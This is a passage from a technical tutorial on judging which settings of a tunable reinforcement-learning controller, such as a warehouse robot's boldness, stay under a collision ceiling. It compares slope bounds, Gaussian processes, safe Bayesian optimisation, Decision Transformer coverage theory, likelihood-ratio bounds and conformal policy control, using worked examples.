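The value of $L$ is a more serious problem. The estimate of 4.75 is the average slope between two tested settings, and the true curve can be much steeper within that gap. For example, the rate might stay at 0.60% until 0.88 and then climb to 1.55% by 0.9, a slope of 47.5. Sampling error also gives the observed slope a standard error of about 1.6.

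*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (Keslin, 2026) explains that tests at only some of the settings cannot give an upper bound on $L$, because $L$ is the steepest slope anywhere. They can give a lower confidence bound, which is the smallest $L$ for which some curve still fits the results reasonably well. Keslin proves that this lower bound approaches the true $L$ as the number of tested settings grows, and suggests using it as an estimate. With only five settings, the estimate may still be too low, which would make the envelope unsafe.

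*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes another way to estimate $L$, which extrapolates from many observed slopes in the motion of a controlled system. A program repeatedly draws a batch of pairs from recorded data, notes the steepest slope in each batch, and fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima. The estimate is the end point of the fitted distribution. This may work well for a robot's motion, because a robot records thousands of movements, but five tested settings form only ten pairs.

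That leaves knowledge from outside the tests. For a speed limit, stopping distances might give a rough idea of how fast risk can grow, but it is hard to see where such knowledge would come from for a number fed into a neural network.

### Gaussian processes

Gaussian process regression replaces the hard limit on slope with a statistical description of smoothness. It treats the unknown curve as a random draw from a family of curves in which nearby settings tend to have similar values. The engineer chooses an average level $m$ and a kernel, a function that gives the covariance between the curve's values at two settings. A common choice is

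$$k(\theta,\theta') = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\theta-\theta')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $s$ is the typical distance of the curve from $m$. The length-scale $\ell$ is roughly the distance over which the curve's values stay closely related.

Suppose that tests at several settings gave the results $y$, each with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The estimate at an untested setting θ and its variance are then

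$$\mu(\theta) = m + \mathbf{k}^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}(y-m), \qquad v(\theta) = s^2 - \mathbf{k}^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k} .$$

Here $\mathbf{k}$ lists the covariances between θ and the tested settings, and $K$ contains the covariances among the tested settings. The estimate is $m$ plus a weighted sum of the differences between the results and $m$. The variance is small near the tests and rises towards $s^2$ far from them.

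The prediction for boldness 0.6 depends heavily on the length-scale. To keep the arithmetic short, the engineer uses only the two neighbouring results, 0.45% at 0.5 and 0.60% at 0.7, with $m$ = 0.58% (the average of all five measured rates), $s$ = 1 point and a noise of 0.16 points.

| Length-scale | Estimate at 0.6 | Standard deviation | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.52% | 0.21 points | 0.87% |
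| 0.1 | 0.52% | 0.61 points | 1.52% |

The setting passes with the longer length-scale and fails with the shorter one, although the estimates are the same. Software usually picks the length-scale that best fits the data, but five tests provide little information about it, and the upper limit usually doesn't account for the error in that choice.

Another weakness of the variance formula is that it depends on where the engineer tested but not on the results $y$. If the robot had collided 40 times at 0.5 instead of nine, the estimate at 0.6 would rise, but with the same kernel the stated uncertainty would stay at 0.21 points, even though such a surprising result should make an engineer less sure of the neighbouring settings. The formulas also assume normally distributed errors, which poorly describes a handful of collisions. A model of the counts, or of the logarithm of the rate, would be better.

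### Choosing the next setting to test

These models are more dependable as guides to where to test next. Level-set estimation searches for the region where a function lies above or below a threshold, using as few evaluations as possible. In *Active learning for level set estimation under cost-dependent input uncertainty*, Inatsu, Karasuyama and colleagues (2019) sort the candidate points into three sets: those whose whole uncertainty interval is on the good side of the threshold, those whose whole interval is on the bad side, and those still unclassified. The search ends when no unclassified points remain. Their rule allows a small tolerance, so an engineer who adopts it should tighten the ceiling by the same amount.

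One simple rule for picking the next test, called Straddle, scores each candidate by

$$1.96\sqrt{v(\theta)} - |\mu(\theta)-\alpha| .$$

A high score means the setting is uncertain, close to the ceiling, or both. With a length-scale of 0.2 and the same simplifications as before, boldness 0.6 scores −0.06 and boldness 0.8 scores 0.30. The next 2,000 episodes should therefore go to 0.8, which could easily fall on either side of the ceiling.

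In *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes*, Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) choose the test that is expected to add the most settings to the accepted region. That goal is closer to what an operator wants, but it can make the search stall. For instance, if the model initially accepts every setting, the search may keep testing the settings that already look best. Zanette and colleagues prevent this by adding a term that directs the search to uncertain settings once the expected gain is small.

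One rule is to accept a setting when the model gives it at least a probability δ of being on the right side of the threshold. This weights a wrong acceptance by δ and a wrong rejection by 1 − δ, so at δ = 97.5% a wrong acceptance counts 39 times as much. Raising δ shrinks the accepted region.

That probability applies to one setting at a time. To cover all $n$ candidates with a total error chance of δ, Inatsu and colleagues use a margin of $\sqrt{2\ln(n/\delta)}$ standard deviations. For 100 candidates and a 5% chance of error, the margin is 3.9 standard deviations, which raises the upper limit at boldness 0.6 from 0.87% to 1.35%, even with the longer length-scale.

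Once the search has found a promising setting, an engineer can run fresh episodes and apply the binomial test to decide whether it passes, without relying on the model. A wrong length-scale then wastes only some episodes. Judging the settings between the confirmed ones still requires one of the assumptions above.

### Searching without unsafe trials

Level-set estimation deliberately tests settings near the limits, and about half of those settings may fall outside them. This does no harm in a simulator, but on a real warehouse floor the search itself should stay within the limits.

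Safe Bayesian optimisation methods can judge untested settings. They start from a setting known to be safe, fit a Gaussian process to the results so far, and try only settings whose pessimistic estimate still meets the limit. Each result may show that more settings are safe. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) applies this approach to tuning robot controllers and proves that every trial is safe with high probability. The proof requires a known upper bound on the true curve's RKHS norm, which measures how large and wiggly the curve is relative to the kernel.

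Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that this requirement undermines the guarantee in practice. They know of no way to derive a limit on the norm from ordinary engineering knowledge. According to *PACSBO* (2024), guessing the limit too high makes the search overly cautious, while guessing too low may lead to unsafe trials. Fiedler and colleagues report that earlier programs usually used a fixed margin instead, typically two standard deviations, which has no theoretical support.

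*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the fuller paper behind their article, tested such margins on 100 random curves with a known norm. The true curve sometimes left the uncertainty band, which led some searches to make unsafe trials. This happened under favourable conditions, since the curves came from the family that the model assumed.

*PACSBO* and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) both estimate the norm from data. Fiedler and colleagues prefer to leave the norm out of the safety argument. Their method, LoSBO, uses the Gaussian process only to suggest which setting would be informative. A separate rule determines whether the program may try that setting, using a known slope limit $L$ and a known maximum measurement error.

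This division of labour is attractive, and an engineer can explain its assumptions to a safety reviewer. But collision data don't have a useful maximum error, because the measured rate can in principle be wrong by any amount. The engineer would have to use the binomial upper bound instead, which leads back to the calculation with $u$ and $L$ for boldness 0.5. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* also objects that estimating $L$ is about as hard as estimating the norm.

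### Provably Lifetime Safe RL

The closest published match to the operator's problem is Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS), from *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025). PLS applies safe Bayesian optimisation to the setting of a trained policy. The policy is a Constrained Decision Transformer trained on recorded data, and its setting consists of a target return and a target cost.

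Wachi and colleagues found that actual cost followed the target less consistently than in the experiments that introduced this type of policy. Depending on the task, the actual cost was above the target, far below it, or above it in one part of the range and below it in another. With a target of 20, a simulated four-legged robot on a task called Ant-Circle incurred an average cost of about 45, while a running robot on another task incurred less than 1. When the target for Ant-Circle was raised to 40, the same network's cost fell to about 32, so the more permissive target made the robot safer. An engineer who assumed that cost rises steadily with the target and interpolated between tested settings would have misjudged this controller's cost.

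There is a theoretical reason to model the gap between target and actual result with a Gaussian process. If the environment is nearly deterministic, the recorded data include episodes like the requested one, and several technical conditions hold, the gap behaves approximately like a draw from a Gaussian process plus a small bias. The random part shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded episodes. But the theory does not give the length-scale for a particular network.

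PLS begins with a cautious pair of targets that is known to meet the cost limit. It runs some episodes there and updates one Gaussian process for return and another for cost. It then enlarges the safe set by the rule

$$\mathcal{Y}_N = \bigcup_{z\in\mathcal{Y}_{N-1}} \{z' : u_N(z) + L\,d(z,z') \le b\},$$

where $z$ is a pair of targets already in the set, $u_N(z)$ is the upper limit on its cost, $d$ is the distance between two pairs, and $b$ is the cost limit. Among the safe pairs that might enlarge the set further, PLS tests the most uncertain one. When little uncertainty remains, it turns to the safe pairs with the highest plausible return.

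Suppose the cost limit is 20, $L$ = 2, and the search varies only the target cost. If the upper limit on cost at a target of 4 is 10, the cost can rise by another 10, so at slope 2 the rule admits targets up to 9. If a test at 9 gives an upper limit of 14, the set extends to 12. If a test at 12 gives 18, it extends only to 13. The steps shorten as the cost approaches the limit, and the search never reaches good settings that lie beyond a bad range.

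The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − Δ, every trial in the search keeps the expected cost within the limit. The required margin grows during the search. For 100 candidate pairs and Δ = 5%, it rises from 4.0 standard deviations at the first test to 5.0 at the tenth. The guarantee also requires a safe starting pair, a valid $L$ and a Gaussian process that describes the true costs well. It covers only the expected cost, so single episodes can still exceed the limit.

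Wachi and colleagues set $L$ to zero in their experiments. The rule as written would then admit every pair once any one pair had an upper limit below $b$, so the program presumably applied the Gaussian process limit to each candidate directly. If so, the safety of the trials depended entirely on the Gaussian process, whose length-scales they had set by hand.

Even so, on nine simulated movement tasks with a cost limit of 20, PLS was the only one of seven methods whose average cost met the limit in every task. Its cost ranged from zero to 90% of the limit. The same transformer with its target set to the limit exceeded that limit on two tasks, with costs of 2.23 and 1.12 times the limit. On a hopping task, where the plain transformer's cost was only 12% of the limit, PLS raised the normalised return from 0.68 to 0.83 and kept the cost under half the limit. With a cost limit of 40, PLS was again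 the only method within the limit on all nine tasks.

Part of this advantage comes from PLS running 20 episodes in the actual environment for each pair it tried, while the six other methods learned only from recorded data. The comparison is therefore good evidence for measuring a policy's real cost before choosing its setting, but weaker evidence for PLS's way of doing it.

Wachi and colleagues also acknowledge that "a small number of unsafe deployments may occur", because the guarantee is probabilistic and an accurate Gaussian process is not always available. In their plots, most trials met the limit, and PLS soon returned to safe settings after a violation. A warehouse robot's violations are collisions, so even a short series of unsafe trials might be too many.

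### Regions with several dimensions

When a setting has four or five components, even drawing the boundary of the envelope is difficult. Krishnan and Deka (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned Koopman Representations for Parameterized Closed-Loop Systems*, build a region by testing random settings and shrinking the region around those that pass. Their settings are lists of four or six feedback gains, for systems such as a pole balanced on a cart. A learned model predicts how the system will move under any such list, and they want to know where they can trust it. The construction has five steps:

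1. Sample settings from the full range and simulate each from a fixed set of starting states. A setting passes if the model's worst error over 12 time steps is at most 15% and the simulated motion stays within its operating limits.
2. Form the convex hull of the passing settings, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all.
3. Sample new settings inside the hull, drop the failures, and form the hull of the rest. Repeat until the hull nearly stops shrinking or enough samples pass.
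4. Retrain the model on data from this hull and test 1,500 new settings. If fewer than 95% pass, shrink the hull and test again.
5. Check the accepted hull once more with 1,500 independent samples.

The final stage took up to 14 rounds. For a two-joint robot arm, the procedure never converged with a permitted error of 15%, so Krishnan and Deka raised it to 20%. This is a reasonable way to find where a model works, but in an acceptance test it would mean changing the criterion after seeing the results.

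Krishnan and Deka stress that membership of the region mainly shows that the model predicts well there. It can predict well even where the system crashes. The check on operating limits concerns the system's real behaviour, but it covers only 12 steps, or about half a second. In a separate experiment, controllers chosen from the regions stabilised all six test systems from the tested starting states.

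An engineer could keep the procedure and replace the prediction test with the acceptance criteria for collisions and return. That would take far more simulation, because even the shortest test of a 1% ceiling needs 299 clean episodes per setting, or nearly 450,000 for a batch of 1,500 settings. It would also share a weakness of convex hulls.

Suppose that the warehouse robot has separate settings for speed and following distance, each from 0 to 1. It passes everywhere in the square from 0.2 to 0.8, except in a disc of radius 0.07 around (0.5, 0.5). In this disc it tends to arrive at crossings together with the forklifts. A 3 × 3 grid of tests gives these results:

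| | Distance 0.2 | Distance 0.5 | Distance 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 0.8 | pass | pass | pass |
| Speed 0.5 | pass | fail | pass |
| Speed 0.2 | pass | pass | pass |

The convex hull of the eight passes is the whole square, including the point that failed. More sampling would not exclude the disc from the hull, because passing settings surround it. The disc covers 4.3% of the square, so about 64 of 1,500 samples would fail, and the square would be accepted with a pass rate of 95.7%. If the disc were somewhat larger, the pass rate would be too low, but shrinking the hull would cut good settings at the edge and leave the disc in the middle.

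Krishnan and Deka acknowledge that their procedure imposes convexity without establishing it, and they make no probabilistic claim about untested settings. The independent samples would support a limited claim. If 75 of the 1,500 fail, the engineer can be 95% confident that at most about 6% of the region's volume is bad. But an operator chooses one setting and may keep it for months, and if that setting is bad, it doesn't help that most of the region is good. It would be safer to use a set of small boxes around passing tests, each no larger than a slope limit allows, though the number of boxes grows very quickly with the number of components.

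### Abrupt changes

A slope limit and a smooth Gaussian process both fail if the controller's behaviour jumps. For example, the crash rate jumped from 0 to 10% when the controller switched from the detour to the narrow passage at a risk level β of 2/3. Tests at 0.6 and 0.7 would give 0 and 10%, and a straight line between them would predict 8% at 0.68, where the true rate is already 10%. The assumption that the crash rate never falls as β increases still holds here.

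Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026) point out in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* that a search for the point where a curve equals its limit may have no answer. In the passage example, the crash rate jumps past 1%, so no risk level gives exactly that rate, but a clear boundary still separates the settings that pass from those that fail. A smooth Gaussian process blurs the jump and may put the boundary in the wrong place.

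They therefore discard the measured values and keep only the labels "above the threshold" and "below it". A support vector machine, a standard classifier, draws a boundary that separates the two groups with as wide a gap as possible. The program generates many candidate points along this boundary, picks a well-spread batch, runs the simulator there, and redraws the boundary. Spreading the batch matters because a program that picks only the most uncertain points tends to test the same stretch of boundary repeatedly.

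Three simulations with jumps or very steep changes show the difference. In one, a ball rolls over a hill between two hollows, and the task is to predict which hollow it ends up in. The Gaussian process did well with few runs, but unlike the classifiers, it never reached a score of 0.97 within 250 runs, on a scale where 1 means a perfect boundary. On a model of a genetic switch, it never reached 0.95 from any starting sample, and it also did poorly on a model of a breaking dam. The score treats wrong acceptances and wrong rejections alike, but for an envelope it is most important to avoid wrong acceptances.

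Betti and colleagues assume that the simulator gives the same output every time, but collision test results vary from run to run. For the warehouse robot, each label would be the outcome of a 2,000-episode test, and a setting with a true rate of 0.5%, half the ceiling, would still be labeled "fail" about one time in five. The method also refines a boundary that the first samples revealed, so it may never find a separate failing region such as the disc in the square.

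With a single setting and a rate that only rises, the engineer does not need a classifier. The engineer can test 0.8, then 0.85 if it passes or 0.75 if it fails. These two tests use 4,000 episodes and narrow the gap between the highest pass and the lowest failure from 0.2 to 0.05, whether the rate climbs smoothly or jumps. The engineer must reserve part of the permitted 5% for these extra tests before the first test.

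## Judging settings beyond the tested range

Suppose the engineer had tested the warehouse robot only at boldness 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the operator then asked for 0.9. The measured collision rates are 0.10%, 0.20% and 0.45%. The best-fitting straight line through these rates predicts 0.78% at 0.9, which is under the 1% ceiling, while a straight line fitted to their logarithms predicts 1.99%. The real test at 0.9 gave 1.55%, so an engineer who relied on the first line would have approved a setting that exceeds the ceiling.

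One more test, at 0.7, would not have exposed the mistake. The straight line predicts 0.60% there, exactly the measured rate, while the line in logarithms predicts 0.94%. The engineer would have had good reason to prefer the straight line, even though it is wrong by a factor of two at 0.9.

Allowing for sampling error helps only partly. The three collision rates come from two, four and nine collisions, so the straight-line prediction has a standard error of 0.29 percentage points and a 95% upper limit of 1.25%. That limit would have excluded the setting, but the measured rate was even higher, because the limit accounts for chance in the counts but not for a wrong choice of curve. The straight-line prediction for return is also too optimistic. A line through 52, 61 and 68 predicts 84 at boldness 0.9, where the test gave 76.

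The assumptions that helped between tested settings help much less beyond them. If collisions only rise with boldness, the test at 0.5 gives a lower limit on the rate at 0.9 but no upper limit. The steepest slope among the first three results is 1.25 points per unit of boldness, about a quarter of the slope between 0.7 and 0.9. A Gaussian process with the average of the three rates as its mean level, a length-scale of 0.2 and the same noise as before gives an estimate of 0.29% at 0.9. This is lower than the rate measured at 0.5 because the estimate drifts back to the mean level away from the tests. The verdict also depends on the typical spread $s$, which three tests can hardly determine. The 95% upper limit at 0.9 is 1.9% if the engineer sets $s$ to 1 point and 0.77% if $s$ is 0.3 points.

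### Untested and untrained settings

Suppose the robot's training program drew boldness evenly between 0 and 1. A boldness of 0.95 is then outside the tested range but within the training range. The engineer doesn't know what the network learned to do there, but further tests can show it. A boldness of 1.2 is worse, because no training episode rewarded or penalised the network's response to such an input. The response is a by-product of how the network fits lower values. It may continue the trend, stay flat or do something else, and the network will output an action without any warning.

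The engineer can still test 1.2 in simulation, and the binomial test is just as valid there because it doesn't depend on how the controller was trained. But there is less reason to expect similar performance at 1.15 and 1.25. If the operator needs 1.2, retraining the controller over a wider range is usually better.

Each component of a setting can be inside its training range while the combination is nearly new to the network. Rowe and colleagues drew twelve numbers independently for each simulated driver, including a collision weight between 0 and 3. They run the finished policy at a "careful-driver" setting, where the collision weight is 3, the top of its range. Six of the other numbers are also at an end of their ranges, including the penalties for leaving the road and for running a red light. The chance that a random draw puts all seven within a tenth of the range from those ends is one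 in ten million. The camera-based network they evaluate trained for about 750,000 agent episodes (150 million agent steps, at about 200 steps per episode), so it probably never trained on a setting that close to the one it now runs at.

It nevertheless had the highest average driving score of the methods compared on the photorealistic simulator HUGSIM, so it evidently generalised from episodes in which only some of the weights were extreme. In the hardest scenarios, where other vehicles try to cause a crash, it often yielded and got stuck. It scored 21.6 there, while a faster planner trained by imitation scored 32.5. To get still more caution about collisions from this weight, an operator would have to set it outside the training range.

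### Transfer to new cost limits

In 2023, *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* claimed that a policy could adapt safely to cost limits for which it had no data. Simulated robots collected data under three limits, 20, 40 and 60. The method learns from these data to estimate return and cost as functions of the limit. It then uses the estimates to find the best actions under other limits and trains the policy on those actions. So an "unseen" limit is one under which no robot collected data, although the policy may have trained on it with estimated costs.

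The tests covered limits from 10 to 70 in steps of 5, with five training seeds and 50 episodes per seed. The table covers only unseen limits and gives the average cost above the limit, counting zero when the policy stayed within it. V-SAC-Lag, one of the two comparison methods, gives the limit to the network as an extra input. C-TRPO-Lag, the other, combines the actions of policies trained separately for the nearest limits.

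| Task | New method | Limit as an extra input | Combined policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | 0.83 | 6.29 | 5.59 |
| Car, circling | 1.49 | 12.74 | 9.14 |
| Drone, circling | 0.47 | 14.97 | 7.23 |
| Drone, running | 0.33 | 9.96 | 60.39 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 3.25 | 7.76 | 0.03 |

The middle column is most relevant to ordinary tunable controllers, which also take the setting as an extra input. Controllers trained at only three values transferred poorly on every task, which is a good reason to draw the setting from a continuous range. The new method did much better, but its excess of 3.25 on the last task would be a serious breach if the limit were 10.

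These averages are also weak evidence about extrapolation, because they mix limits inside the range from 20 to 60 with limits outside it. The limits of 65 and 70 are easy to satisfy, since a policy that still behaved as it did at 60 would stay within them. Only the limits of 10 and 15 require a policy to be more cautious than any of the data-collecting policies had to be.

The paper also proves a bound on the excess cost:

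$$\text{excess} \le \frac{z\,B(p)}{N^{\beta(p)}}\;\sigma K\sqrt{M} .$$

Here $N$ is the number of limits with data, $z$ depends on the confidence level, and $K$ and $M$ describe the size and number of the network's learned features. The proof assumes that the features depend on the limit through a polynomial of degree $p$ plus random error of size σ, and $B$ and β are functions of that degree. Collecting data at more limits shrinks the bound. The bound holds only inside the interval over which the engineer spaces those limits evenly, so an interval from 20 to 60 does not cover 10 or 70. Nobody knows σ for a real network, so the formula shows how the error should shrink but can't supply a number for an envelope.

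### Asking for more than the data contain

An operator can type in any target return, including one beyond the tested range. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) steers a network with such a target, lowering it after each step by the reward just received. In a small demonstration, a network trained only on random walks through a graph found the shortest paths when given the highest possible return as its target. For a simulated hopping robot, a network learned from the training history of a policy that reached about a third of an expert's score. The network scored 83 on a scale where the expert scores 100.

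Much of what looks like extrapolation in results like these may be selection of good episodes. Chen and colleagues also trained a plain imitator on only the best tenth of the data. It scored 65.9 against the transformer's 67.6 on another set of recordings of the hopping robot, and 78.8 against 74.0 on a walking robot. A high target may therefore work mainly by selecting which of the recorded episodes the network imitates.

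The theory that followed shows why this matters. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a network would do with unlimited data. If $\pi_0$ is the policy that collected the data and $g$ is the requested return, the network takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)} .$$

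It favours the actions that most often led to $g$. If no episode from that state reached $g$, the denominator is zero, so the data do not determine an action. A real network still produces one, based on what it learned from lower returns.

For returns that do occur, they prove a limit on the disappointment. Let $p$ be the smallest share of episodes, over all starting states, whose return equals the request. Let η be the largest chance that a step turns out differently from its usual result, and let $H$ be the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. If $J$ is the average return actually achieved, then

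$$g-J \le \eta\left(\frac{1}{p}+2\right)H^2 .$$

In a deterministic environment η is zero, and the policy achieves what the operator requests if the data contain it. With 100 steps, $p$ = 1% and η = one in a million, the shortfall is at most 1.02 out of a possible 100. With η = one in a thousand, the bound gives no useful guarantee because it rises to 1,020, about ten times the largest possible return.

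A small example from the paper shows the danger. One action always returns 0.99, and another returns 1 once in 100 times and 0 otherwise. Only the second action has ever produced a return of 1, so if the operator asks for 1, the network always chooses that action and averages 0.01. A request for 0.99 would work here. In another example, the good action succeeds 99% of the time but is rare in the data, and no request makes the network choose it more than half the time.

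Coverage can also require a very large number of episodes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task in which the number needed grows as $10^{H/2}$, where $H$ is the number of steps, which is ten billion for 20 steps. The method learns from the returns of whole episodes, and in general it cannot join the good half of one episode to the good half of another.

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* extended the bound in 2026 to requests for a return and a cost together, so $p$ is now the share of episodes that match both. Suppose 10% of the recorded episodes have the requested return and 10% have the requested cost, but fast episodes are rarely safe, so only 0.1% have both. Then $1/p$ rises from 10 to 1,000, and the bound is about 84 times looser. A request for high return and low cost can therefore fail even though each number is common in the data.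 The theorem limits how far the cost can fall below its target, but operators need a limit on how far the cost can rise above the target. The same reasoning probably gives one, but the paper's inequality does not.

An engineer can use the idea without the formula by counting the recorded episodes close to the requested pair. If there are hardly any, the setting is an extrapolation, even if each of its two numbers looks ordinary on its own.

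The paper's remedy is to give more weight in training to episodes that combine high return with low cost, and to add a penalty on predicted cost. Over 34 simulated tasks, the plain constrained transformer's cost, averaged over three limits, was above the limit on 11 tasks, and the improved version's was above it on five. The improved version therefore still needs testing before anyone relies on its cost setting.

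A cost target can also leave the training range during a run. The software subtracts each cost from the target as it occurs. If the target is 10 and the robot incurs a cost of 12, the next input is −2. No training episode contains a negative remaining cost, so unless the software stops the count at zero, the network receives an input outside its training range just when the robot has exceeded its cost limit.

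### A bound from the change in policy

Cloete and colleagues avoid guessing the shape of a curve. They start from a tested base policy and limit how much a new policy may differ from it. In every state, the new policy may choose an action with at most α times the probability that the base policy gives it. (This α is a ratio of at least 1, not the ceiling on collisions.)

The bound follows from writing out the probability of one particular episode. It is the probability of the starting state, multiplied at each step by the probability of the action taken and by the probability of the state that results. Changing the policy leaves the starting state and the environment's responses as they were, and each action's probability grows by a factor of at most α. After $T$ steps, the whole episode is at most $\alpha^T$ times as likely as before. This is true of every episode that ends in a collision,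 so if the base policy collides with probability at most ε, adding up all those episodes gives

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} \le \varepsilon\,\alpha^T .$$

The engineer can compute the bound without a model of the environment or a test of the new policy, but the bound grows exponentially with episode length. With ε = 0.1% and episodes of 100 steps, it is 0.27% at α = 1.01 and 13% at α = 1.05. To keep it under 1%, α can be at most 1.023.

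Such ratios allow very little change. If both policies choose a single number, such as a steering angle, from a normal distribution, α = 1.05 lets the average move by only about 5% of the base policy's standard deviation. The new policy's standard deviation must also be smaller than the base policy's, or the ratio would grow without limit for extreme actions. A base policy that always takes the same action in a given state allows no change, because any other action has zero probability under it.

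A test of the bound used a simulated robot that had to drive to a goal around a hazard. Episodes were shortened to 21 steps, partly by having the controller act a tenth as often. About 10,000 episodes of the base policy gave an upper bound of 0.9% on the failure rate, counting a missed time limit as a failure. Faster policies were then run for 1,000 episodes at each of many values of α.

| α | Bound from the ratio | Upper bound from 1,000 test episodes | Average steps to the goal |
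|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | about 2.5% | 14.0 |
| 1.12 | 10% | about 2.5% | 13.7 |
| 1.25 | about 100% | about 2.5% | |
| 100, trained with the limit in force | none | about 2.5% | 12.0 |

The test figures are upper bounds, so the measured failure rates were lower. If the tests used the same very high confidence as the base policy's bound, a bound of 2.5% corresponds to three or four failures in 1,000 episodes. The ratio bound was already useless at α = 1.25, but the tests showed no visible deterioration even at α = 100. The robot gained about 2% in speed within the range where the ratio bound is informative.

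Large ratios can be harmful. A second fast policy, trained without regard to the hazard, failed far more often as α rose towards 100, and its average path then crossed the hazard. The bound uses only the ratio, so it has to cover such a policy as well. It also assumes that at every step the new policy shifts as much probability as possible towards the episodes that collide.

If a controller takes its setting as a network input, an engineer can compute the ratio in recorded states by running the network with each setting and comparing the action probabilities. But the bound requires the limit to hold in every state, including unrecorded ones. Cloete and colleagues enforce the limit at run time by replacing the proposed action distribution at each step with the nearest one that respects α.

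### Conformal policy control

The ratio bound uses only the base policy's overall failure rate. A tester usually also knows which actions the base policy took and which of them ended badly. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses those records to estimate the risk of a bolder policy before it runs.

They combine a safe policy $\pi_0$ with an optimised policy $\pi_1$ by capping the likelihood ratio between them. In situation $x$, the combined policy takes action $a$ with probability proportional to

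$$\min\bigl(\pi_1(a\mid x),\; m\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\bigr),$$

where the cap $m$ is the setting. A very small cap gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the optimised policy.

Suppose the warehouse robot must decide whether to wait or go at a crossing. The safe policy goes 10% of the time and the fast policy 80%. In 1,000 recorded decisions, the safe policy went 100 times and had two collisions, both after going. If the combined policy goes 50% of the time, five times as often as the safe policy, each recorded collision counts five times, and the estimated collision rate is 10 in 1,000. The engineer then adds one imaginary collision for the next, unknown case, as in standard conformal risk control, but gives it the largest weight any case could have.

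| Cap $m$ | Chance of going | Weight of each collision | Adjusted collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 1 | 0.30% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 2 | 0.60% |
| 1 | 33% | 3.3 | 0.997% |
| 2 | 50% | 5 | 1.49% |
| 8 | 80% | 8 | 2.38% |

With a ceiling of 1%, the engineer works up from the smallest cap and keeps the last value before the first failure, which is a cap of 1. The combined policy goes three times as often as the safe one, although nobody has run it yet.

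The direction of the search matters when risk does not rise steadily. Suppose the adjusted rates on another scale were 0.5%, 1.2% and 0.9%, from the most cautious setting to the boldest. Standard conformal risk control would choose the boldest setting, because its rate is back under the ceiling. Prinster and colleagues' generalised version also requires every more cautious setting to pass, so it would choose the first. This protects against choosing a setting whose rate is low only by chance, but it misses good settings that lie beyond a failing one.

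Searching in this order does not by itself guarantee that the risk stays within the ceiling. When the setting acts on the loss directly, their theorem limits the average risk to the ceiling plus $K\epsilon$. Here $K$ is the greatest rate at which a single case's loss can change with the setting, and $\epsilon$ is the average change in the chosen setting when one calibration case replaces another. The theorem does not cover collisions, because the outcome of an episode jumps from 0 to 1 at some value of the setting, so no finite $K$ exists.

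Putting the setting into the policy solves that problem. Action probabilities change smoothly with the cap, even though a collision is still all or nothing. The guarantee for collisions is then

$$\text{average risk} \le \alpha + \max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)\,\delta ,$$

where α is again the ceiling and δ is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration record is replaced. The extra term is large for rare events. With a ceiling of 1%, a δ of only 1% raises the guaranteed limit to almost 2%. In the crossing example the whole calculation depends on two collisions, so δ could easily be larger. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which in practice take too long to compute, so the program approximates them.

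The experiments cover three different tasks. In medical question answering, the setting was a confidence threshold below which the program deleted claims, and the risk was the share of false claims among those it kept. Raising the threshold can increase or decrease that share. Over 25 random splits of the data, the generalised conformal method kept the share at or below every target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives, including Learn-then-Test. Part of that advantage comes from its weaker guarantee, which limits the risk only on average, while Learn-then-Test limits it with high probability.

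In the second experiment, a program chose which data to learn from and had to keep infeasible choices to 20%. It did so on all three datasets, sometimes with a lower prediction error than the unrestricted program. The third experiment used artificial problems that imitate the design of biological sequences. The share of infeasible proposals rose above 80% when there was no limit. With a limit somewhat above 60%, the program wasted fewer trials and found slightly better sequences. These results are encouraging for exploration, but limits of 20% and 60% are far looser than a collision ceiling of 1%, where the outcome depends on a handful of records.

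The crossing example has one decision per case, but a long robot episode has many, and their weights multiply. If an episode has 100 decisions and the new policy makes each recorded action 1.05 times as likely, the episode's weight is about 131, the same growth that ruins the ratio bound. A few episodes can then dominate the estimate. The method is therefore easier to apply to a single choice, such as a route or a manoeuvre, than to hundreds of steering commands.

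Both approaches also assume a stationary environment, meaning that the same action in the same situation has the same chance of each result as before. The calculation corrects only for the change in the robot's own behaviour. If forklift drivers start to brake later because the robot no longer waits for them, engineers can't estimate the new collision rate from the old collisions. Prinster and colleagues recommend recalibrating when the mix of situations shifts. The theorem of Cloete and colleagues can allow for a changed environment, but only if the engineer can put an upper bound on how much more likely each possible response has become.

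### Moving outward one test at a time

None of these methods is strong enough to justify approving a distant setting of the warehouse robot without a test, but they can help the engineer decide how far away the next test should be. An engineer who has tested up to 0.5 can use the more pessimistic of the two curves, the line in logarithms. It predicts 0.94% at 0.7 and 1.36% at 0.8, so 0.7 is a sensible setting to test next. The test at 0.7 gives 0.60%. When the engineer refits the line with that result included, it predicts 0.93% at 0.8 and 1.27% at 0.9, so the next test should be at 0.8. The engineer uses the curves only to choose which setting to test, and whether that setting passes still depends on the binomial test on fresh episodes.

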